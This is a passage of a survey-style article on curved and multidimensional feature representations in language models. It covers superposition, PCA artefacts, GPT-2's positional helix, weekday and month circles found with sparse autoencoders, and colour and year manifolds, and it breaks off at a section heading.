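# Curved and multidimensional representations in language models beyond calendar and arithmetic concepts

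## What it means for a concept to take up several dimensions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and keep a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, then adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

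An activation is the list of numbers that makes up the residual stream at one token and one layer. One can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and track how the point moves as some property of the text changes, such as a temperature or the depth of nested brackets. Often the points for successive values fall along a straight line. In a growing number of cases they bend into a curve or spread over a surface, so what looks like a single quantity takes up several dimensions.

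### Directions and superposition

A direction is a one-dimensional line in this space. To read a quantity along it, one multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, which gives a single number. The idea that directions represent meaning goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software assigned to words. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though such analogies worked less consistently than their fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75 percent on one test of such analogies and below 30 percent on a larger one.

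Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the idea into the linear representation hypothesis. They use "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. Under the hypothesis, each feature *i* has a direction W*ᵢ* and a strength x*ᵢ*, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over the features present. They expected this because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a later layer can pick up a feature stored this way with one weighted sum. Lee and colleagues count 16 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They also distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute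 because its defenders can always reply that a given counterexample is not among the features it covers.

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model gives its features directions that are only almost perpendicular. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the readings of the others, but the disturbance stays tolerable if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but represented more of them, at oblique angles, when each was usually absent.

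*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that the hypothesis combines: linear representation, which concerns how features add up to form the activation, and linear accessibility, which concerns how precisely the next layer can recover each feature with a linear readout. Under superposition, linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility.

### Multidimensional but still linear

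A feature can behave linearly without being one-dimensional. Chris Olah made this point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that different features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense by scaling up. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper. A colour could occupy three dimensions and still add to whatever else the activation represents, and most interpretability methods would still work.

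*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the correction and proposed a formal test for when a cloud of points counts as one multidimensional feature rather than several simple ones. Its circles of weekdays and months remain the familiar example of concepts that need more than one direction. Such features are linear in the sense that they lie inside a multidimensional subspace, a flat region spanned by a few directions.

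*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats a concept as a set of possible values together with a notion of which values are near each other. Time, for example, is a line, and the places on a map are a plane. The model assigns each value a point, and together the points form a manifold, which is a curve if the concept is a line and a sheet if it is a plane. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for any curve, however twisted. Its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the whole manifold.

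### A worked example

Suppose a model stores a quantity t, which runs from 0 to 10, as the point (t, (t − 5)²). At t = 0 the point is (0, 25), at t = 5 it is (5, 0), and at t = 10 it is (10, 25). The points form a parabola, which has intrinsic dimension one and ambient dimension two.

A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a concept's value from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Trained on this representation, it will learn a weight of 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, and it will recover every t without error. This shows that t is available along some direction, but not that the representation is one-dimensional, because the representation may also vary along other directions.

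The straight line from the point for t = 0 to the point for t = 10 has its midpoint at (5, 25). The point for t = 5 is (5, 0), and no value of t gives (5, 25). The probe outputs 5 at both points, so it can't distinguish them. Researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by moving an activation in a straight line from one value towards another. If the values lie on a curve, this can move the activation off the curve and into a region that no ordinary input produces, and there is no guarantee about how later layers will process it.

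One reason a model might use a curve is that a later layer can then pick out middle values with a single threshold. In the example, the second coordinate is below 1 for exactly the values between 4 and 6. On a straight line, no single threshold separates the middle from both ends. In Modell's general form, the point for value z is a sum u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z), where each u is a direction and each f is a function of the value. The shape of the manifold determines which functions a linear readout can recover. For the parabola, these are t, (t − 5)², and any weighted sum of the two.

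The example also shows how principal component analysis (PCA), a common tool, can mislead. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then repeatedly finds the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation. Researchers use it to reduce thousands of dimensions to a few they can plot. When PCA is applied to the parabola at the eleven whole-number values of t, the first component is the vertical coordinate, which accounts for 89 percent of the variance but puts 0 and 10 in the same place. The order of the values is entirely in the second component, which accounts for the remaining 11 percent, so a researcher who discarded it as noise could not recover t. Olah similarly warned that in real models the later components may be essential to the geometry.

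Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another method, and they need no labels. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token. A feature's tuning curve plots its average strength against the values of a concept. The method suits concepts represented by single directions, but when the representation is curved, several SAE features may each cover one stretch of the curve.

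### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for curved representations varies widely in strength. The weakest evidence is a shape that appears in a projection of the representations. Stronger evidence is a shape that still appears in held-out data and after controls. The strongest is a demonstration that altering the shape changes what the model does.

Most reports begin with a projection. They usually average the activations of all tokens that share a value and then run PCA on these means, as *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes. Averaging removes much of the variation from other concepts, but it can also make the representation look cleaner than it is, because the means may trace a neat curve while the individual tokens scatter widely around it or form separate clusters.

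PCA can also produce misleading curves, so a curve in a plot is a reason to investigate further but little more by itself. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA returns wave-like components when data change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting two of these waves against each other may produce an arch or a loop. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that in these phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and slower waves account for more of the variance. The paper studies networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and argues that the patterns it found are real partly because they include a split between even and odd proton numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce.

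Held-out data and controls make the shape take a risk. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, set candidate shapes against one another. Each candidate dictates how far apart any two values ought to lie. If the hours of the day form a circle, 23:59 and 00:00 should nearly touch; if they form a line, they should be at opposite ends. The method learns the linear projection W that best reproduces those distances on one part of the data. On the rest it computes the stress

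S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance that the candidate shape dictates between values i and j, and both sums run over all pairs. Low stress means a good fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, among them lines, circles and separate clusters. The scores often bunched together, so they named a winner only when its lead over every rival was statistically significant. Another useful control is to shuffle the labels, so that each activation carries the wrong value, and check that the fit collapses.

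Failed probes need the same caution as successful ones, because a linear probe for the wrong variable can make a linear representation look nonlinear. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while linear probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues sensibly conclude that a claim about linearity means little without the model, layer, feature and dataset it applies to.

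A model may not use a shape found in its activations, even if the shape is well tested. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention can test use. In patching, the researcher replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input; in steering, the researcher shifts the activation. Both methods test whether the output changes as predicted. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a version of steering for curved representations in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters sort activations into five to ten bins by the concept's value, find the centre of each bin, and move one prompt's activation from centre to centre in small steps. This path roughly follows the curve, whereas a straight push would cut across it.

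Interventions sometimes find no effect. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found the numbers from 0 to 100 laid out in a U shape inside the model GPT-2, but found that the U had no causal role. Replacing everything in a subspace can show that the model uses the subspace, but to show that the curvature matters, researchers must also compare movement along the curve with movement across it.

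### Which concepts, and why those

Whether a concept could form a curve at all depends partly on what kind of variable it is.

| Type | What its values are like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | They vary smoothly, with no gaps | Temperature |
| Ordinal | They come in steps with a fixed order | Nesting depth of brackets |
| Periodic | They run in order and return to the start | Hue |
| Nominal | They are distinct, with no order | Breed of dog |
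| Hierarchical | They are kinds within kinds | Mammal within animal |

Hue is circular, and a loop cannot fit on a line without overlapping itself, so hue needs at least two dimensions. Temperature and nesting depth could each fit in one dimension, so when a model represents them along a curve through several, the extra dimensions need explaining. A high dimension count is not evidence of a curve, because nominal variables can take up many dimensions without forming one. For example, four categories at equal distances from one another form a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions, and k equidistant categories take k − 1.

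Most of the documented curves seem to fall in the first three rows of the table. Lee and colleagues' survey includes token position, the numbers in addition problems and the elements of the periodic table among the exceptions to storage along single directions, and classes sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the gender of words as linear. Modell's list of the continuous concepts studied so far includes number, time, space, colour, emotion, ideology and the evolutionary descent of species. It is unclear whether the known cases really cluster among continuous and ordered variables and, if they do, whether that reflects how models represent concepts or which concepts researchers have chosen to study.

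Curved representations may have been found mostly for ordered concepts because curvature is more useful for them, or because researchers can recognise them more easily. A curved path lets a model single out the middle of an ordered range while keeping neighbouring values close together, and unordered categories such as dog breeds offer no comparable benefit. But order also lets researchers colour the points in a plot, write down the distances a shape should have, and recognise a circle on sight. An intricate surface representing professions or animal species might look like a shapeless cluster when plotted. Deciding between these explanations requires searches that do not start from a list of ordered concepts, and equally careful tests of nominal and hierarchical ones.

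## 2023 and 2024: a helix of token positions and the first automatic search

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token's position as a point on a helix. The model has a table of 1,024 position vectors, one for each place in the longest text it can process. It adds the vector for each position to the vector of the token there, and the sum enters the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, each position vector has 768 entries. Training sets all of these numbers, and the design does not require them to form a pattern.

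### The shape of the position table

In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Yedidia ran PCA on the table of position vectors. In the smallest model, three dimensions account for about 90 percent of the variance, and within them the positions wind around an axis from first to last. The curve has intrinsic dimension one, because position is a single quantity, but it takes up roughly three ambient dimensions. Yedidia pointed out that an engineer would need only one of the 768 entries in each vector. That entry could hold 0 for the first position, 1 for the next and so on up to 1,023, and the positions would then lie on a straight line.

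Yedidia plotted the position vectors of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and saw a clear helix in eight. The ninth, OpenAI's largest, looked only slightly helical. The vectors for the first and last positions are outliers, and in OpenAI's models about the first hundred positions depart from the helix and may use a different subspace.

PCA can produce waves from any smoothly changing data, so the plot alone would be weak evidence. But two earlier observations did not depend on PCA. A Reddit user had noticed that many individual entries of the vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden had noticed a periodic pattern in the cosine similarity between position vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the vectors only drifted smoothly, we would expect their similarity to keep falling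 as positions get farther apart, but it oscillates. Similar oscillations appear in some other models that learn position vectors, such as the smaller versions of Galactica, but most sizes of the OPT models lack them, so training does not always produce a helix.

Yedidia left open why training produces the helix. Readers of the post suggested that it helps with relative position. Many patterns in language depend on how far apart two tokens are, and on a helix a step of N tokens is the same rotation and the same shift along the axis from any starting point. A straight line also has this property, so relative position alone does not explain the helix. One candidate for the rest of the explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. Far along a straight line, position vectors differ mainly in length, and normalisation removes that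 difference. A curve coiled close to the origin can keep 1,024 positions apart without making their vectors long. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which is consistent with this account but does not test it.

### What GPT-2 does with the helix

Yedidia then studied how the model uses position. In a transformer, attention heads move information to the current token from selected earlier ones, and some heads read almost exclusively from the token just before it. Yedidia replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that the ten neighbouring positions in each group had identical vectors. GPT-2's output hardly changed, and its main previous-token head, in layer 4, still read from the right token, although such a head would seem to need exact positions. Performance began to break down only with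 groups of 50 or 100.

The model also gets information about position from the fact that each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Early heads that spread their attention evenly over the preceding text can turn this into a new position signal. To isolate the signal, Yedidia fed the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average activation, which left only what varied with position. By layer 2 the result was another helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the first but with a different shape. Averaging this second helix in groups of ten badly disrupted the early previous-token heads. The layer 4 head was barely affected, because it mostly combines signals that those earlier heads have already written.

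In Yedidia's reconstruction, an early head takes a weighted sum along the tangent of the helix at the current position. Among nearby positions, later ones then score higher. The model blocks attention to future tokens and the head lowers the current token's score, so the previous token gets the highest score. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the position information on the helix, but not that it needs the curve, since a straight line would also give later positions higher scores.

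A helix looks like a circle when viewed end-on, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Yedidia found a circular feature before they did. They distinguish it from their own because position vectors do not represent anything the model works out from the meaning of a text. The vectors depend on how the text divides into tokens, and they sit in a table separate from the model's other parameters. The second helix fits this distinction somewhat less well, because the model's early layers help produce it, but it still encodes position rather than content. The finding is also tied to an older design, since modern models, as Gibson notes, no longer add position vectors to their tokens.

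### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues wanted to find multidimensional representations of concepts without naming the concepts in advance. They needed a rule to distinguish these representations from pairs of unrelated features, such as a text's language and its politeness, which together take up two dimensions but are not a single two-dimensional feature.

Their rule treats a feature as a function that assigns a point in some number of dimensions to each input on which the feature is active. Some inputs are more common than others, so the points have a probability distribution. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

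- The feature is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing a then reveals nothing about b.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that its distribution consists of two parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible, and the authors count it as truly multidimensional. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces each with a score. The separability index is

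S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A low value means that the feature comes apart easily. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over every direction v and offset c. In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a line. The index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin strip around any such line, and ε sets the strip's width relative to how far the points typically lie from the line. A high value suggests that part of the feature really has fewer dimensions.

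Three simple shapes show why the definition needs both scores.

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index at ε = 0.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | Very high | 22 percent | Irreducible |
| Two-dimensional Gaussian cloud | 0 bits | 8 percent | Reducible (separable) |
| One-hot code for three equally common categories | 0.92 bits | 67 percent | Reducible (mixture) |

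On a circle, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to at most two values, and this remains true however the axes are rotated. The mutual information between the coordinates is therefore infinite for a perfect circle, but the estimate is finite because it is computed by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. The strip containing the most points lies just inside the circle's edge, where the curve runs nearly parallel to the strip, and it holds only 22 percent of the points.

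A Gaussian cloud is dense in the middle and thins out in all directions. Some rotation always makes its two coordinates independent, so it is separable. A one-hot code gives each category its own axis, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest, so three categories form the corners of a triangle. The coordinates are not independent, so the triangle would pass a test of separability alone, but if the categories are equally common, a line through two corners contains two thirds of the points. With k such categories the share is (k − 1)/k, which approaches 1 as k grows.

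As examples of reducible features, Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places, which would be separable, and the breed of a dog, which would be a mixture. The definition therefore excludes some maps and some categories before any search begins. In an appendix, they explain that latitude and longitude often occur together but are independent, so it may be wrong to treat them as one feature. But land is spread unevenly over the globe, so the coordinates of real places are not fully independent, and a map of real cities might get a middling score. If a model spaced dog breeds equally far apart, a natural layout for unordered values, the definition would split the representation into simpler parts however many dimensions it occupied. A search that uses this definition therefore can't show whether multidimensional representations are rarer among unordered concepts than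 among ordered ones.

The definition is also purely statistical, since it depends on how often values occur together in text and not on how the model uses them. The paper considers an alternative in which a subspace counts if swapping its contents between two prompts swaps the model's answers, and is reducible if smaller pieces would have the same effect. It rejects this as the main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and so could not be used to search without a target.

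The paper revises the superposition hypothesis to use irreducible features. In this version, an activation is the sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each f is a point on a low-dimensional irreducible feature and each V places that feature in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, as single directions were in the original hypothesis. The paper proves that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the activation's dimension, but the exponent it guarantees is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension. For two-dimensional features, the exponent is a quarter of what it is for single directions.

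### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The search relies on how an SAE represents a circle. Two SAE features are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, but both must then be active on almost every input, and SAE training penalises activity. An SAE with more features can reduce this penalty by spreading them around the circle, so that each point needs only those nearby. Engels and colleagues confirmed this by training small SAEs on artificial points from a single circle. An SAE with two features used both on each point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and activated only some at a time. Neighbouring features then have similar directions, so grouping SAE features by cosine similarity should put those from the same circle together. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the grouping recovered both almost exactly.

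For the smallest GPT-2, the researchers took an existing SAE with roughly 25,000 features for layer 7 and sorted the features into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they ran text through the SAE and rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's features, ignoring tokens on which none of them was active. They applied PCA to the rebuilt points and projected them onto up to four planes, formed by the first and second components, the second and third, and so on. They computed the separability and mixture indices in each plane and averaged each index across the planes. They then ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index.

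The circles in the paper came from an earlier inspection by eye, not from this ranking. That inspection covered about 500 of the clusters, starting with those whose features were most alike, and found three circles: weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. The years are unusual because 1999 is not next to 1900 in time, although the last two digits do start over with each century. In all three cases, the first principal component mainly measures how strongly the feature is present, so the circle appears in the second and third components, and the full shape resembles a cone.

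Of the 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under a second way of combining the two indices, they ranked 8th, 12th and 105th. The recognised circles are therefore unusual among the clusters, although the rank of the months depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. It is less clear that a high score leads to something a person can interpret, since eight clusters outranked the weekdays and the paper does not identify a concept behind any of them. The appendix plots only the top 11 clusters, with the points coloured by the current token and again by the next one. Apart from the weekdays, it singles out two clusters, labelled "such" and "B", in which points seem to group by the next token, independently of the current one. The paper mentions this as possible support for the idea that models track beliefs about what is coming.

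One member of the team also listed the GPT-2 clusters that looked potentially interesting. Besides the three circles, nearly all of them are ordered quantities or pairs of opposites. The quantities include numbers, amounts of money, and the hyphen in number ranges (ordered by the first number), and the opposites include up and down, long and short, and Republican and Democrat. Several clusters showed their pattern along a single component, so they look more like ordinary directions than multidimensional features.

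The team repeated the search on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, with SAEs of 65,536 features that they trained themselves. The earlier clustering method could not easily handle so many features, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, cut any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters in layer 8, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. Only the weekdays and months stood out. The weekday cluster stayed intact over a range of cut-offs, though it merged with everything else at one extreme and broke up at the other. Engels and colleagues also moved activations around these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that the models use the circles to work out dates.

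### Why the search found so little

Only a handful of the thousands of clusters were clear cases of multidimensional features, and all of those represented calendar concepts. The authors suggest four possible reasons. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak to find some features. There may also not be many multidimensional features to find.

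The first reason is plausible because eight uninterpreted clusters ranked above the weekdays, and because the inspection by eye was for known shapes such as circles, which are easy to recognise in a cluster of weekdays. The second is a real limitation of scoring flat projections. A hollow sphere looks like a filled disc from every side, so neither the eye nor the two indices would reveal that it is hollow. The third reason, clustering, matters because SAE features at opposite ends of a curve need not point in similar directions. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a pair on a temperature curve, with one feature for cold weather and one for extreme heat. Searches in 2026 found that grouping by cosine similarity does miss some features that belong together. The fourth reason is the only one that would make the short list of finds reflect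 the models themselves, and the search cannot separate it from the other three.

### "Nonlinear" or "multidimensional"

The paper's original title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, started an argument about terminology, because the circles are multidimensional but still behave linearly. Olah's July 2024 note for Anthropic also worked out what form a curved feature must take if it scales linearly. Each point on the curve must extend into a ray from the origin, with the same meaning all along the ray. The whole curve shrinks to zero as the feature weakens, and a change in meaning corresponds to a change in angle. Engels and colleagues' cones have exactly this form.

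Olah also explained why curved features do not invalidate earlier results about single directions. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature for one value, such as Tuesday, so a researcher who probes or steers for that value alone will still find a direction. However, no ray is special, because a continuous curve has infinitely many of them.

Engels and colleagues accepted Olah's distinction. In the revised paper, they dispute that every representation lies along a single line, but not that activations are sparse sums of representations. They added "One-Dimensionally" to the title to reflect this.

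A harder remaining question was how to tell one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Olah suggested that continuity, such as a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, would be evidence for a single feature. The seven weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon, so their circle at first looks discontinuous. The revised paper reports a test on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in layer 30 of Mistral 7B. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. Continuity also matters for the formal definition, because filling in the gaps lowers the mixture index from 29 percent, the share of points in a strip through two corners of a heptagon, towards the 22 percent of a full circle.

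Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, found it more interesting that the days lie in order than that they have similar directions or even share a subspace. Superposition explains how a model can fit many features into a limited space, but not why Tuesday sits beside Wednesday. The version with multidimensional features doesn't explain this either, because it allows each feature any irreducible shape inside its subspace and would be just as consistent with a circle on which the days were scrambled.

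## Colour, from word similarities in 2021 to a hue circle in 2025

Researchers studying why models place similar values side by side need a concept whose values lie at known distances from one another. Colour is one such concept, because vision scientists have measured how different pairs of colours look to people. The CIELAB colour space summarises such measurements, so that the distance between two points approximates how different the colours look. Its three axes run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. Hue is the angle around the lightness axis, so it runs in a circle.

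### Colour words in models trained only on text

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words as people see colours. The researchers used a survey in which 51 Americans each named 330 colour samples. Each term's position in the CIELAB colour space was the average position of the samples given that name. The main comparison covered the 18 most common terms, all single words such as "red", "turquoise" and "maroon". To get vectors for the terms, the researchers put each into short templates such as "the ⟨object⟩ is ⟨colour⟩", ran these through BERT and two similar models, and averaged the activations.

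They then compared how the two spaces rank pairs of terms by similarity. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, so the rankings agreed on roughly 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. However, fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23, and simple counts of which words occur within three words of each other reached 0.17. Much of the colour structure therefore seems to lie in which words people use together. The agreement came mainly from broad groups of colours. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups did not consistently match human perception.

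A linear probe gave much higher scores, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers represented each colour sample by a weighted average of the vectors for the terms people had applied to it, and trained a linear map from these averages to CIELAB. The map explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variance in held-out samples than a map trained on shuffled colours. But the weights in these averages contain the human naming data. Even if the 18 terms had random vectors, a linear map could recover how often people had called a sample "blue" or "green" and blend the two colours accordingly. This would explain why the simple co-occurrence counts also scored 70 points or more.

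In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested models' answers rather than their activations. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and shades of red, and the models then had to name other colours, such as navy blue. In case the models had memorised tables of names and codes from the web, the researchers also rotated the whole colour space, which gave "red" a different code but preserved the relations between colours. As a further control, they assigned names to codes at random.

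GPT-3 had the right answer among its three attempts 34 percent of the time with the true codes, 36 percent with the rotated ones and 13 percent with the random ones. Memorised tables cannot explain the success with rotated codes. The scoring was equally lenient in all three conditions, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The largest GPT-2 did only slightly better with true codes than with random ones, 19 percent against 16. GPT-3 could evidently use relations between colours, but the experiment does not show what shape those relations take inside the model.

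### From distances in a concept to distances in a model

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) proposed a general account of how distances within a concept relate to distances between its representations. They defined a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a rule for the distance between any two. For hue, the values are angles and the distance is the shorter way around the circle, so 350° and 10° are 20° apart. For a hierarchy, the distance could be the number of steps along the branches of a tree. A feature that can only be present or absent has a single value.

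Like Engels and colleagues, Modell and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of contributions from the features present. They split each contribution into a strength and a vector of length one, whose direction encodes the feature's value. These vectors lie on a sphere, which contains no straight lines, so the theory requires even a simple range such as temperature to form an arc, which takes at least two dimensions.

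Under the continuous correspondence hypothesis, each value of a concept has its own direction, and a small change in the value causes only a small change in direction. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the representation must have the same topology as the concept. Topology concerns which points connect to which, and ignores bending and stretching. A range of values becomes a curve with two ends, a circle becomes a closed loop, and *m* separate categories become *m* separate points. The hypothesis therefore barely constrains the layout of nominal concepts such as dog breeds.

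Matching topology still allows a model to stretch one part of a concept and squeeze another. Modell and colleagues rule this out with another hypothesis: for values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their representations depends only on the distance between them. If φ(z) is the direction for value z, and d is the distance between z and z′, then

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

whenever d is below some threshold. The function g can differ between features, but it must be smooth and must fall as the distance grows from zero.

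Their main theorem follows from these two hypotheses. It states that if a path through the concept has length L, the corresponding path along the manifold has length

√(−2g′(0)) · L,

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. The proof starts from the fact that the squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos. For a short step, the cosine is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is approximately √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up many tiny steps gives the length of the whole path. The conversion factor is the same everywhere, so the manifold works like a map with a fixed scale, provided one measures along its surface. Mathematicians call such a match an isometry, up to a choice of unit.

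An example shows why distance should be measured along the curve. Suppose a model represents a hue angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2. These points form a closed loop in four dimensions, and two hues at angular distance d have a cosine similarity of (cos d + cos 2d)/2. Distance along the loop is always about 1.58 times the change in hue in radians, so the loop meets both hypotheses. Yet opposite hues have a similarity of 0, while hues only 120° apart have a similarity of −0.5. Cosine similarity alone would therefore put the opposite hues closer together, whereas distance along the loop gives the right order.

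The theorem assumes, without explaining why, that training would produce such a fixed scale. This assumption still has to be tested for each concept. The paper's proposed reason for the extra dimensions is that they let later layers read more functions of the value, as the parabola illustrates.

### A loop of colours and a stretched century

Modell and colleagues tested their account of colour on text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. People use such models for search and similar tasks, and generally compare the vectors by cosine similarity. A link between cosine similarity and meaning is therefore more likely to appear in an embedding model, and it may not hold in the residual stream of a model that writes text.

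The colour names came from a large online survey by the webcomic XKCD. The researchers put each name into the prompt "The color of the object is ⟨color⟩. What color is the object?" and used PCA to reduce the resulting vectors to three dimensions. The colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. The loop was bent and uneven, and the researchers considered an isometry with the hue circle only "weakly plausible". Dates of the year gave a much better match in the same model, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the loop and distance in the calendar.

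The authors describe the colours as following a cycle of hues rather than another scheme such as wavelength or RGB. They have good evidence against wavelength, which would put red and violet at opposite ends of a line. Their evidence against RGB is much weaker, because they removed names for colours with low saturation or high brightness, along with names that did not obviously refer to a colour and some further outliers. In the RGB cube, the greys run along the diagonal from black to white, and the saturated colours surround that diagonal in the order of the colour wheel. Removing the greys empties the middle and leaves a ring, so a model that stored the whole cube could have produced a similar loop.

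To study how the model represents years, the researchers returned to layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 and to the SAE features in which Engels and colleagues had found a circle of twentieth-century years. They rescaled the points to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, where the years looked like a curved timeline. They measured distance along it by linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. Ranking the points by their distance from 1900 put them in almost perfect chronological order (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99).

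However, the years were unevenly spaced, with recent years farther apart than early ones. The researchers then replaced the ordinary distance between years with the distance between values of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. These new distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The rank correlation cannot distinguish the two scales, because both put the years in the same order. The topology shows that the model has a timeline, but detecting the stretching requires measuring distances.

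The correlation of 0.99 overstates the evidence for the logarithm, because the researchers introduced it after the even scale had failed and tested it on the same points. Any unbranched curve with two ends will match a range of values perfectly if the range can be stretched freely, so the theory makes a real prediction only when the distances are fixed beforehand. A simple formula tied to the model's release date is much more constrained than free stretching, but other formulas that widen the gaps towards 2000 might fit nearly as well. Applying the same formula to a model with a different release date would be a better test.

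Modell and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Noise can falsely link distant parts of a curve and distort many of the measured distances, so researchers often have to remove links by hand. For the text embeddings, the simple distances fit only after PCA had discarded most of the dimensions, although the discarded components often had clear structure too. The model's representation of colour similarity is probably richer than a circle of hues.

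### From a loop to a surface

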